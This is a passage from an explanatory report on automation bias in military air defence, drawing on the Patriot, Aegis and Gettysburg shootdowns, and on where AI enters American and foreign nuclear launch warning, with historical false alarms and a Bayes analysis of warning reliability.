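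The Army had not prepared its crews to catch such mistakes. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, it taught them to react quickly and trust the system without question. Operational tests had revealed problems with classification, but operator training relied on routine drills and did not cover them. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had faded.

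After the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby, apparently to give commanders a second look before firing. The crew that shot down the F/A-18 was working under this new safeguard. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that radar interference created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The officer either did not know what the order would do or forgot under pressure.

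*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, a similar system that defends warships. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy had several sailors help identify each aircraft, even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode, and taught them that the equipment could fail. Because the two systems had comparable functions, much of the difference in how crews relied on them came from training and doctrine.

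Aegis crews have made serious mistakes too. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The crew would not have fired if they had relied on the Aegis data. It correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew, who were fighting Iranian ships at the time, reported a military aircraft descending.

Distrusting equipment also doesn't necessarily make a crew slower to fire. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft might be faulty. But it still told crews to assume an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and the aircraft did not give the correct response.

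In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both airmen in the first jet ejected and survived. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship's data link and identification equipment had been failing for weeks, but sailors wrongly believed both were working. After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed before a watch officer gave any order to stop. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blamed too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" (roughly, colleagues stepping in to stop a mistake) on the cruiser.

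These cases suggest that training and doctrine influence which mistakes crews make. They do not show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach leads to fewer mistakes, because there were only a few accidents and they happened under very different conditions.

### How many errors survive a review?

Suppose a decision-support system nominates 1,000 targets and 10% of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 100 errors leaves 20 wrong targets on the list, while one who catches 20% leaves 80.

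| Share of 1,000 nominations that are wrong | Errors left if the reviewer catches 80% | Errors left if the reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 80 |
| 5% | 10 | 40 |
| 2% | 4 | 16 |

A more reliable machine can leave more errors in the final list if people check its output less carefully. For example, if better software cuts the errors in a list of 1,000 items from 100 to 50, but the reviewer catches only 20% of them instead of 80%, the number left rises from 20 to 40. These catch rates are invented, and no experiment has shown such a large drop among targeting staff. But a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

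People also find it hard to stay alert for rare events. After the Patriot shootdowns, Major General Michael Vane described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion article in Military Times, argues that people whose only job is to approve a machine's actions lose concentration and eventually the skill to supervise it.

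Staff at a busy headquarters may have too many target nominations and too little time to check them. Suppose 10% of nominations are wrong, a careful check takes ten minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a glance takes two minutes and catches 20%. Ten reviewers working for ten hours have 6,000 minutes. If they must review 1,000 nominations, they can check 500 carefully and glance at the rest, which leaves 50 errors. With a list of 600, they could check every nomination carefully and leave only 12. The 20-second checks that Israeli officers described for Lavender would be an extreme case, although Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

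Time helps people catch a machine's mistakes only if they use it to question the machine's output. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 of its branch managers because of faulty accounting software (not AI). Its staff accepted the software's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and believed instead that hundreds of managers were stealing.

A high catch rate can also be misleading by itself. A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 nominations would catch all 100 errors, but would also reject 900 correct nominations. A fair test of human review has to count both wrong approvals and wrong rejections.

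### Which remedies work?

Training probably helps, but the evidence is mixed. The West Point results count somewhat against Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent automation bias. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events didn't follow the script. The Army had not made the training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

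The kind of training matters too. The Defense Science Board recommended exercises that are confusing and include unannounced surprises, because routine drills mainly teach people to follow a procedure. A short introduction to AI might even make people rely on it too much, if Horowitz and Kahn are right that people with a little background in AI rely on it most.

**Confidence displays** help only if the displayed confidence reliably indicates accuracy. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested and 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. For comparable members of the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets' response was sensible given what they knew, but both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong in the experiment, so the label gave the cadets no real protection against bad advice.

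Explaining the software's answer can increase misplaced trust in it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the answer and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much mental effort could increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who knew little about AI. A headquarters might therefore do better to have an officer identify a building before seeing the software's label than to show the label with a paragraph of reasons.

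Warnings are easy to ignore. In the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the driver had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Tesla added more prominent alerts to two million cars in December 2023, but the American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear whether the changes had worked. Too many warnings can also confuse people. When Air France Flight 447 stalled over the Atlantic in 2009, a flood of alerts made it very hard for the pilots to understand what was happening.

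A minimum decision time would prevent instant approvals. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to cancel an obvious mistake, but not to look for evidence that isn't on the screen. The limit would have done little to help the officer who readied the Patriot launchers without realising they would fire.

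**A second reviewer** can remove most of the remaining errors, but only if the two people tend to miss different ones. If two reviewers each catch 80% of 100 errors independently, the first leaves 20 and the second leaves four. If each catches only 20%, they leave 64 between them. But if both consult the same outdated database, as two analysts might have done for Minab, the second may catch none of the errors the first missed. Similarly, several people on the Gettysburg could have objected, but many of them shared the false belief that their equipment worked. A second reviewer is much more useful if they have a different source, such as a recent photograph, and don't know what the first decided.

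Some tasks are safer without human intervention. F/A-18 pilots, for example, keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier because manual corrections make a crash more likely (Kahn, 2025, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*). Hawley accepts that Patriot needs a high level of automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

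Tighter human control can also make a weapon useless when it is needed. After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Crews often had too little time to get permission to fire at a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from the war. The crews shot down no more friendly aircraft, and Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles that they needed to intercept.

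## How does nuclear launch detection work, and where does AI enter?

A large rocket burns for a few minutes, and infrared satellites can detect its hot exhaust from tens of thousands of kilometres away. The rest of the warning process determines what the rocket is, where it is going and whether the detection is real. The American warning system is by far the best documented.

### From ignition to a leader's decision

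If Russia fired an intercontinental missile at the United States, SBIRS, a group of American infrared satellites, would probably be the first to detect its exhaust plume, once the missile had climbed above any thick cloud. Software would compare the plume's brightness and movement with those of known missiles to estimate the missile's type and rough course. The plume disappears when the engines stop, but a computer can still estimate the likely area of impact from the missile's speed and direction.

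*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, an Institute for Security and Technology (IST) primer by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), explains that the launch detection system automatically generates an alert if the data passes preset thresholds, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic path. The alert goes to command centres, including one at the Pentagon, where officers compare it with other sources.

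Radars in Alaska, Greenland and England cover the shortest routes over the Arctic. They can measure a missile's path precisely, but only after it rises above their horizon. A radar can first detect an object at height *h* from a distance of *R* arccos(*R*/(*R* + *h*)), where *R* is the Earth's radius. This is about 1,800 kilometres for a missile 250 kilometres up, and 3,600 kilometres for one 1,200 kilometres up. The missile therefore flies for several minutes before a distant radar can confirm the launch.

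Meanwhile, officers judge how likely it is that the attack is real. They check whether the sensors are working and agree with one another, and whether there is any other reason to expect an attack. For example, a single missile launched when tensions are low is more likely to be a test than the start of a war.

If the warning still looks credible, a series of conference calls begins. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes three stages. The first calls assess the warning, a missile attack conference confirms the details and discusses responses, and a final conference oversees the sending of any orders. The calls follow a script and connect the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces.

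The president alone can order a nuclear attack. He would choose from prepared options and prove his identity with codes on a card he keeps close. Staff would then send a short encrypted order to the crews. The staff could recall bombers, but not missiles.

### How many minutes are left?

Hays puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for missiles fired from submarines. A submarine-launched missile takes roughly 11 minutes to fly 2,000 kilometres on an ordinary path, and some of that time passes before anyone detects it.

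The president doesn't get all of this time to decide. Suppose assessing the warning takes officers three minutes, setting up the conference and briefing the president takes four, and receiving the order and launching the missiles takes crews five. These figures, which total 12 minutes, are illustrative, not official.

| Attack | Warning | Other steps | Left for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental, longest warning | 30 minutes | 12 minutes | 18 minutes |
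| Intercontinental, shortest warning | 15 minutes | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Submarine-launched, from about 2,000 km | About 10 minutes | 12 minutes | None |

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. That is within the range of decision times for an intercontinental attack. Waiting for radar confirmation could use up much of that time.

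The deadline applies to launch on warning, which is meant to launch land-based missiles before enemy warheads destroy them in their silos. Submarines at sea would probably survive, so a president could also wait for the first explosions, or for the whole attack to end, and still retaliate. Hays notes that American plans include elements of all three approaches, and that Washington deliberately does not reveal which it would use.

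The table also shows where faster software could help. If it cut the assessment from three minutes to one, a president with three minutes to decide would have five. Displaying data a few seconds sooner would make almost no difference.

### Why two kinds of sensor?

According to Saltini and colleagues, the American system issues an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. Hays suggests, however, that a detection by SBIRS satellites alone might be enough to wake the president. Both can be true if officers make the first calls based on satellite data but wait for a second source before treating the attack as confirmed.

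The Pentagon calls this principle dual phenomenology because the two sensors should rely on different physical effects. Sunlight reflecting off high cloud might look like a rocket plume to an infrared camera but produces no radar echo. Space debris may produce an echo, but it has no burning engine for an infrared camera to detect. A second infrared satellite would be less useful than a radar because the same reflection might fool both satellites.

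Suppose the satellites and the radars each produce ten false detections a year, at random times. Either system alone would produce a false warning almost every month. If officers believe a warning only when both systems detect a launch within ten minutes of each other, they can expect about one false match every 260 years. The expected number per year is 10 × 10 × 20/525,600, where 20 is the length of the matching window in minutes (ten on either side of a detection) and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year.

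This protection makes it more likely that a real attack will be missed. If each sensor detects 95% of real attacks, both detect only about 90%. Radar coverage also has gaps. Hays warns that the United States is more exposed to missiles arriving from the south because it has shut down its south-facing warning radars in Texas and Georgia. In 2021, China tested a weapon that could take such a route.

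The calculation depends on the sensors failing independently, and a badly designed AI system could undermine that independence. If one program combined the satellite and radar data into a single score, an error in that program could make the two sensors appear to agree. Engineers could reduce this risk by showing officers each sensor's result alongside the combined score.

SBIRS satellites have passed a strict certification process for nuclear use, but the Pentagon is adding many smaller, cheaper satellites, some of which may contribute to warning without that certification. Hays asks how much weight officers should give this lower-quality data, especially if AI helps to combine it. The certification rules are classified, so outsiders can't tell how the Pentagon would test a machine-learning program.

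### Which functions use AI?

Where AI enters launch detection depends on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 specialists and officials, concludes that AI is already part of American early warning. Shanahan saw no evidence of plans to put AI directly into NC3, but the difference is mostly one of definition, because the FAS report counts fixed-rule software, which it calls "classic AI". The report says the United States is probably exploring machine learning as well, but that it is unclear whether the country is considering generative AI, such as language models.

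The table therefore separates fixed rules from newer methods.

| Function | Fixed-rule software | Machine learning and language models | Public evidence for the newer methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering sensor data | In use | Being developed | Moderate: missile-defence experiments |
| Classifying launches | In use | Being developed | Moderate: a named contractor and customer |
| Fusing sources | In use | Being developed | Moderate: the Pentagon has asked companies for software |
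| Forecasting an attack from intelligence | Unclear | Proposed for nuclear warning | Weak: mainly statements of interest |
| Maintaining networks and equipment | In use for status reports | Proposed; related cyber-defence tools being developed | Moderate for the cyber tools, weak for use in NC3 |
| Revising strike options | In use to display options | Proposed | Weak: mostly inference from official plans |

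**Filtering** removes signals that are obviously not missiles. American engineers automated some of this work in the 1950s because the first missile-warning radars produced too much clutter for people to sort by hand. The US Missile Defense Agency has since experimented with AI that tells missile paths apart from those of other objects. One proposal would use AI to look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. This could prevent false warnings without requiring the AI to determine whether an attack is under way.

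**Classifying** a launch means identifying the kind of object the sensors have found. By the 1970s, American satellites could automatically distinguish a missile plume from the background. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Agahi also describes a proposal to extend a very old technique by comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles. A learned classifier might make this comparison more accurately, but it could misclassify a new type of missile.

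**Fusing** combines the satellite and radar data into one picture. An American system called Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment already does this automatically, and according to Saltini and colleagues, its algorithms also characterise the threat.

Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit asked companies in September 2026 for software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence, and produces alerts with confidence scores. The software should display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. The unit wants it to work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or in an automated process.

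This is strong evidence that the Pentagon wants AI to help identify missile threats, but it doesn't show that such software works. Nor does it show that nuclear warning officers will use it, because the project covers space and missile threats in general. The Pentagon could fully automate interceptors while keeping people in charge of nuclear warnings. But the two missions share sensors, so AI could plausibly enter nuclear warning through missile defence. Senior officers also expect AI to have a key role in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*.

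**Forecasting** is the attempt to predict a launch. A program might combine satellite images of missile trucks leaving their garages with intercepted messages and reports of leaders moving to bunkers. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues that the American military is increasingly adding AI to systems that predict launches. It links this to "left of launch" operations, which are meant to stop a missile on the ground through cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes.

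AI can probably help analysts find missile trucks, since Maven already does similar work with other vehicles. Predicting an attack is much harder, because the same signs could also mean an exercise, a bluff or fear of being attacked. The specialists at the FAS workshop considered predicting an adversary's behaviour one of the riskier uses of AI.

**Maintaining networks** includes predicting when an antenna will fail and finding another route for messages if an enemy jams one. The workshop participants agreed that AI for maintenance carried little risk and could improve safety. Hays classes rerouting messages as a medium risk because a program could accidentally leave a key official out of the discussion. DARPA is developing software agents that defend military networks from cyberattack, but this work isn't specific to nuclear forces.

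**Revising strike options** means changing the list of attacks available to the president as a crisis develops. Saltini and colleagues write that command centres already use software to present options and their consequences quickly, and other software to compose the coded orders once a person has decided. They expect AI to go further, continually generating and ranking new options. As with the missing night attack on the bridge, an option could be left out, and the president might have only a few minutes to notice.

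Risk depends heavily on how a program's output is used. The workshop participants considered rule-based data fusion for early warning relatively low-risk. Hays puts automated threat assessment in the highest risk category if it uses opaque models and drives a decision to launch on warning. A classifier could be fairly safe if it only prompted an officer to check a second sensor, but very dangerous if its alert went straight to the president as a confirmed attack.

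### What Strategic Command has said

General Anthony Cotton, then the head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and that people would keep authority over nuclear decisions. According to Saltini and colleagues, his statement was the command's first annual statement with a separate section on AI and NC3, and Cotton considered AI central to modernising NC3. He wanted AI to process data, share information with allies and support decisions.

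The statement shows that Strategic Command intends to use AI, but contains little about what it has installed. Cotton also told the Senate that the command needed data scientists and better computing platforms, which suggests that much of the work was still at an early stage. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had made no explicit policy decision to use AI at the critical decision points of NC3.

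His successor, Admiral Rich Correll, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and autonomous weapons were changing the character of war, according to The Washington Times (2026). He was speaking about warfare in general, so his comment adds little to what is known about nuclear warning.

Saltini and colleagues go further than the official statements and call it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI is already under way. Part of their evidence is that OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with American nuclear weapons laboratories and the agency that oversees them. But those projects involve scientific research and testing the models' nuclear knowledge, and the military runs the warning system, so they are weak evidence that language models help to detect missiles.

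American NC3 consists of more than 200 systems, many of them decades old, and the FAS report says much of it is not modern enough to run AI soon. It also says the United States has no known guidance for judging proposals to add AI, or for comparing them with simpler changes such as moving away from launch on warning, which would give a president far more time than faster software could.

### Russia, China and other nuclear states

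Russia, like the United States, has early-warning satellites and a network of large radars. No public evidence shows that it uses machine learning to interpret data from either. Saltini and colleagues describe both countries' command systems as vast and decades old, with hundreds of connected parts.

China has a simpler system and less old equipment to replace, which could let it adopt new technology faster. It is also expanding its early warning system, and Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping. The Pentagon believes China is moving towards launch on warning, which would give it more reason to want fast data processing. The FAS workshop participants thought the Chinese military favoured AI and more centralised command, but acknowledged that little public information was available. They also said that China and the United States each assume the other is pursuing nuclear uses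 of AI. Those assumptions are not evidence that either country has put AI into a warning system.

Britain hosts one of the American warning radars. Britain and France rely mainly on submarines that could survive an attack, so they have less need to decide how to respond before missiles land. India and Pakistan are neighbours, so some missiles could cross between them in a few minutes. Both have centralised command systems with less infrastructure, which Saltini and colleagues say raises concerns about single points of failure. There is no good public evidence that any of these four countries uses machine learning for nuclear warning.

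### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Perimeter system, the best-known example of nuclear automation, is older than modern machine learning. Engineers designed it to make retaliation possible even if an attack killed Soviet leaders. Western writers often call it the "Dead Hand", a name that makes it sound fully automatic.

The most detailed public account comes from Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who worked on the system, and from David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with him. They describe a sequence of three conditions. First, the leadership had to activate the system, presumably during a crisis. Second, the system had to lose contact with the military command. Third, sensors had to detect signs of nuclear explosions, such as light, radiation and ground tremors.

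If all three conditions held, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep underground bunker. They could then launch command rockets, which would fly across the country and radio launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles. The Soviet military tested this arrangement in November 1984, when a command rocket's signal launched a missile, and put the system into service in 1985.

Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a version without the duty officers but did not build it. Some other former Soviet officials have described a more automatic system, and no published technical documents settle the matter, so the human role is fairly well supported by testimony but unproven. It is also unclear how much freedom the officers had. They would have been cut off from their leaders, their instruments would have indicated nuclear explosions, and they would have had orders for exactly that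 situation.

Unlike launch on warning, Perimeter waited for explosions. Yarynich argued that this made it safer. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation was still possible if the attack was real. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the officers would have no reason to launch. The argument depends on the sensors working and on the officers not mistaking another disaster for a nuclear attack.

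The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. There is no public evidence that Russia has added AI to it. In the United States, the defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued since 2019 that the country needs its own automated system, partly because faster missiles leave the president little time. The FAS report cites their 2024 article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More Than Ever*, as an example of the pressure to delegate nuclear decisions to machines.

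## How often have nuclear warnings been false, and would AI help?

No country has ever attacked another with nuclear missiles, so every warning of such an attack has been false. Duty officers dismissed most of these warnings within minutes, but a few reached a head of state or led bomber crews to start their engines.

### What American officials counted

The best official figures cover January 1979 to June 1980. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conference calls in which American command centres assessed possible launches. Officers held 3,703 routine calls in those 18 months, almost seven a day. They held another 147, about two a week, because something they detected might have threatened North America. Four alarms went further and brought in senior officers, but none reached the last stage, which includes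 the president.

Each routine call followed a real signal or a change to the sensors, so these calls were not really false alarms. Computer faults caused two of the four serious alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980. Another came in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a missile launched from a submarine. A four a.m. phone call about it left William Odom, a White House military aide, wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). The remaining alarm came in March 1980, when the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise and one of them seemed at first to be heading for the United States.

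NORAD, the American-Canadian command that assesses warnings, estimated that its equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody recorded these incidents before June 1980. Repairs followed, but Bowsher (1985), the head of Congress's audit office, testified in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events "have not stopped". There seem to be no comparable public figures for recent years, or for the Soviet and Russian system at any time.

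### Moon echoes, test data and a faulty chip

The moon caused a false alarm on 5 October 1960, less than a week after a new warning radar at Thule in Greenland began operating. The radar's pulses bounced off the rising moon and returned 2.6 seconds after they were sent. By then the radar had sent out more pulses, so the echoes seemed to come from something much closer.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, says the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty, and notes that some accounts describe panic. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* says bombers waited on runways until an engineer, woken at home, worked out the cause. But Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, say the system predicted no points of impact, and that both NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran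 the nuclear bombers, treated the alarm as false. Their formerly secret history, written for the Pentagon, is probably more reliable because it was not meant for the public. It is unclear how long the alarm lasted.

On 9 November 1979, screens at several command centres falsely showed a huge Soviet attack. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow got into the live warning display. This differs from the usual explanation, which is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

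Ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and officers ended the alarm after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. It helped that some officers were sceptical from the start because there was no acute crisis. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but did not get the money. After the alarm, the military built a separate test site, which cost $16 million according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

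A badly designed test message and a failing chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD's computers constantly sent the other command centres a test message in the format of a real warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip, which cost 46 cents, began randomly replacing some zeros with 2s. At about 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first reading, the command ordered bomber crews to start their engines.

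Hart and Goldwater report that officers recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command centres had different numbers on their screens. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reports that the alarm still took 33 minutes to end. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off 11 minutes after NORAD had judged the information false. Three days later, NORAD ran the computers in the same configuration to find the fault. The false missiles reappeared, and the bomber crews started their engines again in an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

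Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system had worked, because people caught the computer's mistake. Podvig is less reassured, because the officers kept following checklists triggered by the false display even though they had sensor data showing no attack. He asks what would have happened if the display had been an AI assessment that NORAD itself could not explain. Nobody came close to ordering a launch, so the senators' conclusion is fair in that respect, but 33 minutes is longer than an intercontinental missile takes to arrive.

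Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, reportedly got a call at three in the morning about 250 Soviet missiles, then another about 2,200. He was a minute away from waking the president when a third call cancelled the warning. The National Security Archive dated this to November 1979, whereas Podvig links it to June 1980. The figure of 2,200 would fit June 1980, when a chip was inserting 2s.

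### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of an American missile, then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker that had to validate such warnings. The likely cause was sunlight, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line, so high clouds could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor.

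Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he knew the satellite warning system was new. Soviet radars could not have quickly confirmed or ruled out an attack, since they gave about 15 minutes' warning compared with about 30 from the satellites. Petrov reported a false alarm without waiting for them.

The popular claim that Petrov personally prevented a nuclear war overstates his role. Several levels of command stood above him, and Soviet forces at the time planned to retaliate after nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, not on a satellite warning alone. But Petrov could not know what his superiors would do with a confirmed warning, and Soviet leaders then feared a Western attack.

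On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a real rocket that resembled an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. It was a Norwegian rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the warning crew, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase", which he would use to authorise a nuclear launch.

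Yeltsin and his advisers concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch (Smithsonian Magazine, *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*). A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) casts doubt on that claim, because several sources say that officials in Moscow quickly realised the mistake.

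### RYAN, a computer model of the risk of war

The Soviet Union also tried to predict an attack before any missile left the ground. In 1981 the KGB, its main intelligence service, made it a priority "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy", as its chairman put it in a speech (National Security Archive, 2018). The programme became known as RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". KGB officers abroad looked for signs such as ministry lights on late at night and unusual blood donation drives.

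RYAN also included a computer model, which the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an American oversight panel, described in a 1990 report. The model combined some 40,000 weighted factors to compare Soviet power with American power, which it fixed at 100. The KGB considered a Soviet score of 60 safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The theory was that the United States would be more tempted to attack as the Soviet Union grew weaker, but the score could also fall because the Soviet economy was doing badly.

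The reports from abroad had a different flaw. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that his colleagues did not believe the alarming signs they reported, but sent them because Moscow had asked for them. More reports of this kind therefore added little evidence.

### Why a good sensor can still be wrong most of the time

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a warning is real. Call an attack on a given day *A* and a warning on that day *W*. Write P(*W* | *A*) for the chance of a warning if there is an attack. There are two ways to write the chance that both happen:

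P(*A*) × P(*W* | *A*) = P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*)

Dividing both sides by P(*W*) gives Bayes' rule:

P(*A* | *W*) = P(*A*) × P(*W* | *A*) / P(*W*)

A warning can occur with or without an attack, so P(*W*) = P(*A*) × P(*W* | *A*) + P(no *A*) × P(*W* | no *A*).

Nobody knows the true rates, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and a sensor detects 99.9% of attacks but gives a false alarm on one in a thousand days without an attack. Over a billion days there would be 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 999 of them and give about a million false alarms. A warning would therefore have only about a 0.1% chance of being real.

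The table shows how this changes with a second sensor, a fault that affects both sensors, and a crisis that raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand. With two sensors, officers believe a warning only if both detect an attack. If the sensors are independent, both give a false alarm on one day in a million. The shared fault raises that to one day in 10,000.

| Situation | Real warnings per billion days | False warnings per billion days | Chance that a warning is real |
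|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, one sensor | 999 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Calm, two independent sensors | 998 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| Calm, two sensors with a shared fault | 998 | about 100,000 | 1% |
| Crisis, one sensor | 999,000 | 999,000 | 50% |
| Crisis, two independent sensors | 998,001 | 999 | 99.9% |

A shared fault that occurs once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, is enough to remove most of the benefit of the second sensor. Even a 50% chance that an attack is real is far too low to justify launching missiles, because a president who launched on those odds would start a nuclear war by mistake half the time.

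The assumed rate of one false alarm every thousand days is low by historical standards. Four serious alarms in 18 months is about one every 137 days. A crisis may also make false alarms more common, for example because both sides hold exercises and move missiles. If the single sensor's false alarm rate rose tenfold in the crisis, a warning would have about a 9% chance of being real instead of 50%.

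Petrov's reasoning fits the same rule. He thought a real attack would almost never begin with five missiles, so P(*W* | *A*) was very small for the warning he had. The same argument could be badly wrong if the enemy planned to open with a small strike on the leadership.

### What could AI improve?

Supporters of AI in warning hope for better filtering, more sources and more time. The calculation suggests that filtering could be very useful. If a learned filter cut one sensor's false alarms tenfold without missing more attacks, officers would have a tenth as many to deal with, though a warning from that sensor alone in calm times would still be false about 99% of the time. The filter would also raise the chance that a joint warning from that sensor and a second, independent one was real, from 50% to about 91%. Detecting 99.99% of attacks instead of 99.9% would barely change any of these figures.

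Engineers also have suitable examples for training such a filter. Sensors have recorded sunlight, clouds and other harmless signals for decades, and Forden and colleagues called Russia's collection of natural phenomena "enviable" in 2000. Real launches are plentiful too. Wainstein and colleagues report that one American system detected 198 of 210 Soviet long-range test launches in 1966 and 1967.

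More sources can help when someone already has the missing information, as in 1995, when Norway had given advance notice of its rocket launch. Agahi also points out that technical failures caused several of the past alarms, so software that detects faulty equipment could be valuable.

AI might help most by giving leaders more time. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, argues that faster analysis could give leaders longer to decide and to calm a crisis. It could also give a second sensor time to report. In the calculation, if one sensor gives a warning and an equally good, independent one detects nothing, the chance of an attack returns to what it was before the warning. But leaders have to use the extra minutes to wait. Higgins (2025), in *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, warns that states might instead automate to respond faster, which would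 use up the time AI had saved.

The historical alarms offer a rough test of these hopes.

| Alarm | What changed afterwards | What AI might have added |
|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Engineers filtered out moon echoes | Probably little, unless its training examples included moon echoes |
| Test data, 1979 | Testing moved to a separate site | A comparison with the sensors, which officers made anyway |
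| Faulty chip, 1980 | A new message format and automatic checks | An alert that the numbers were implausible, which a simple rule could also give |
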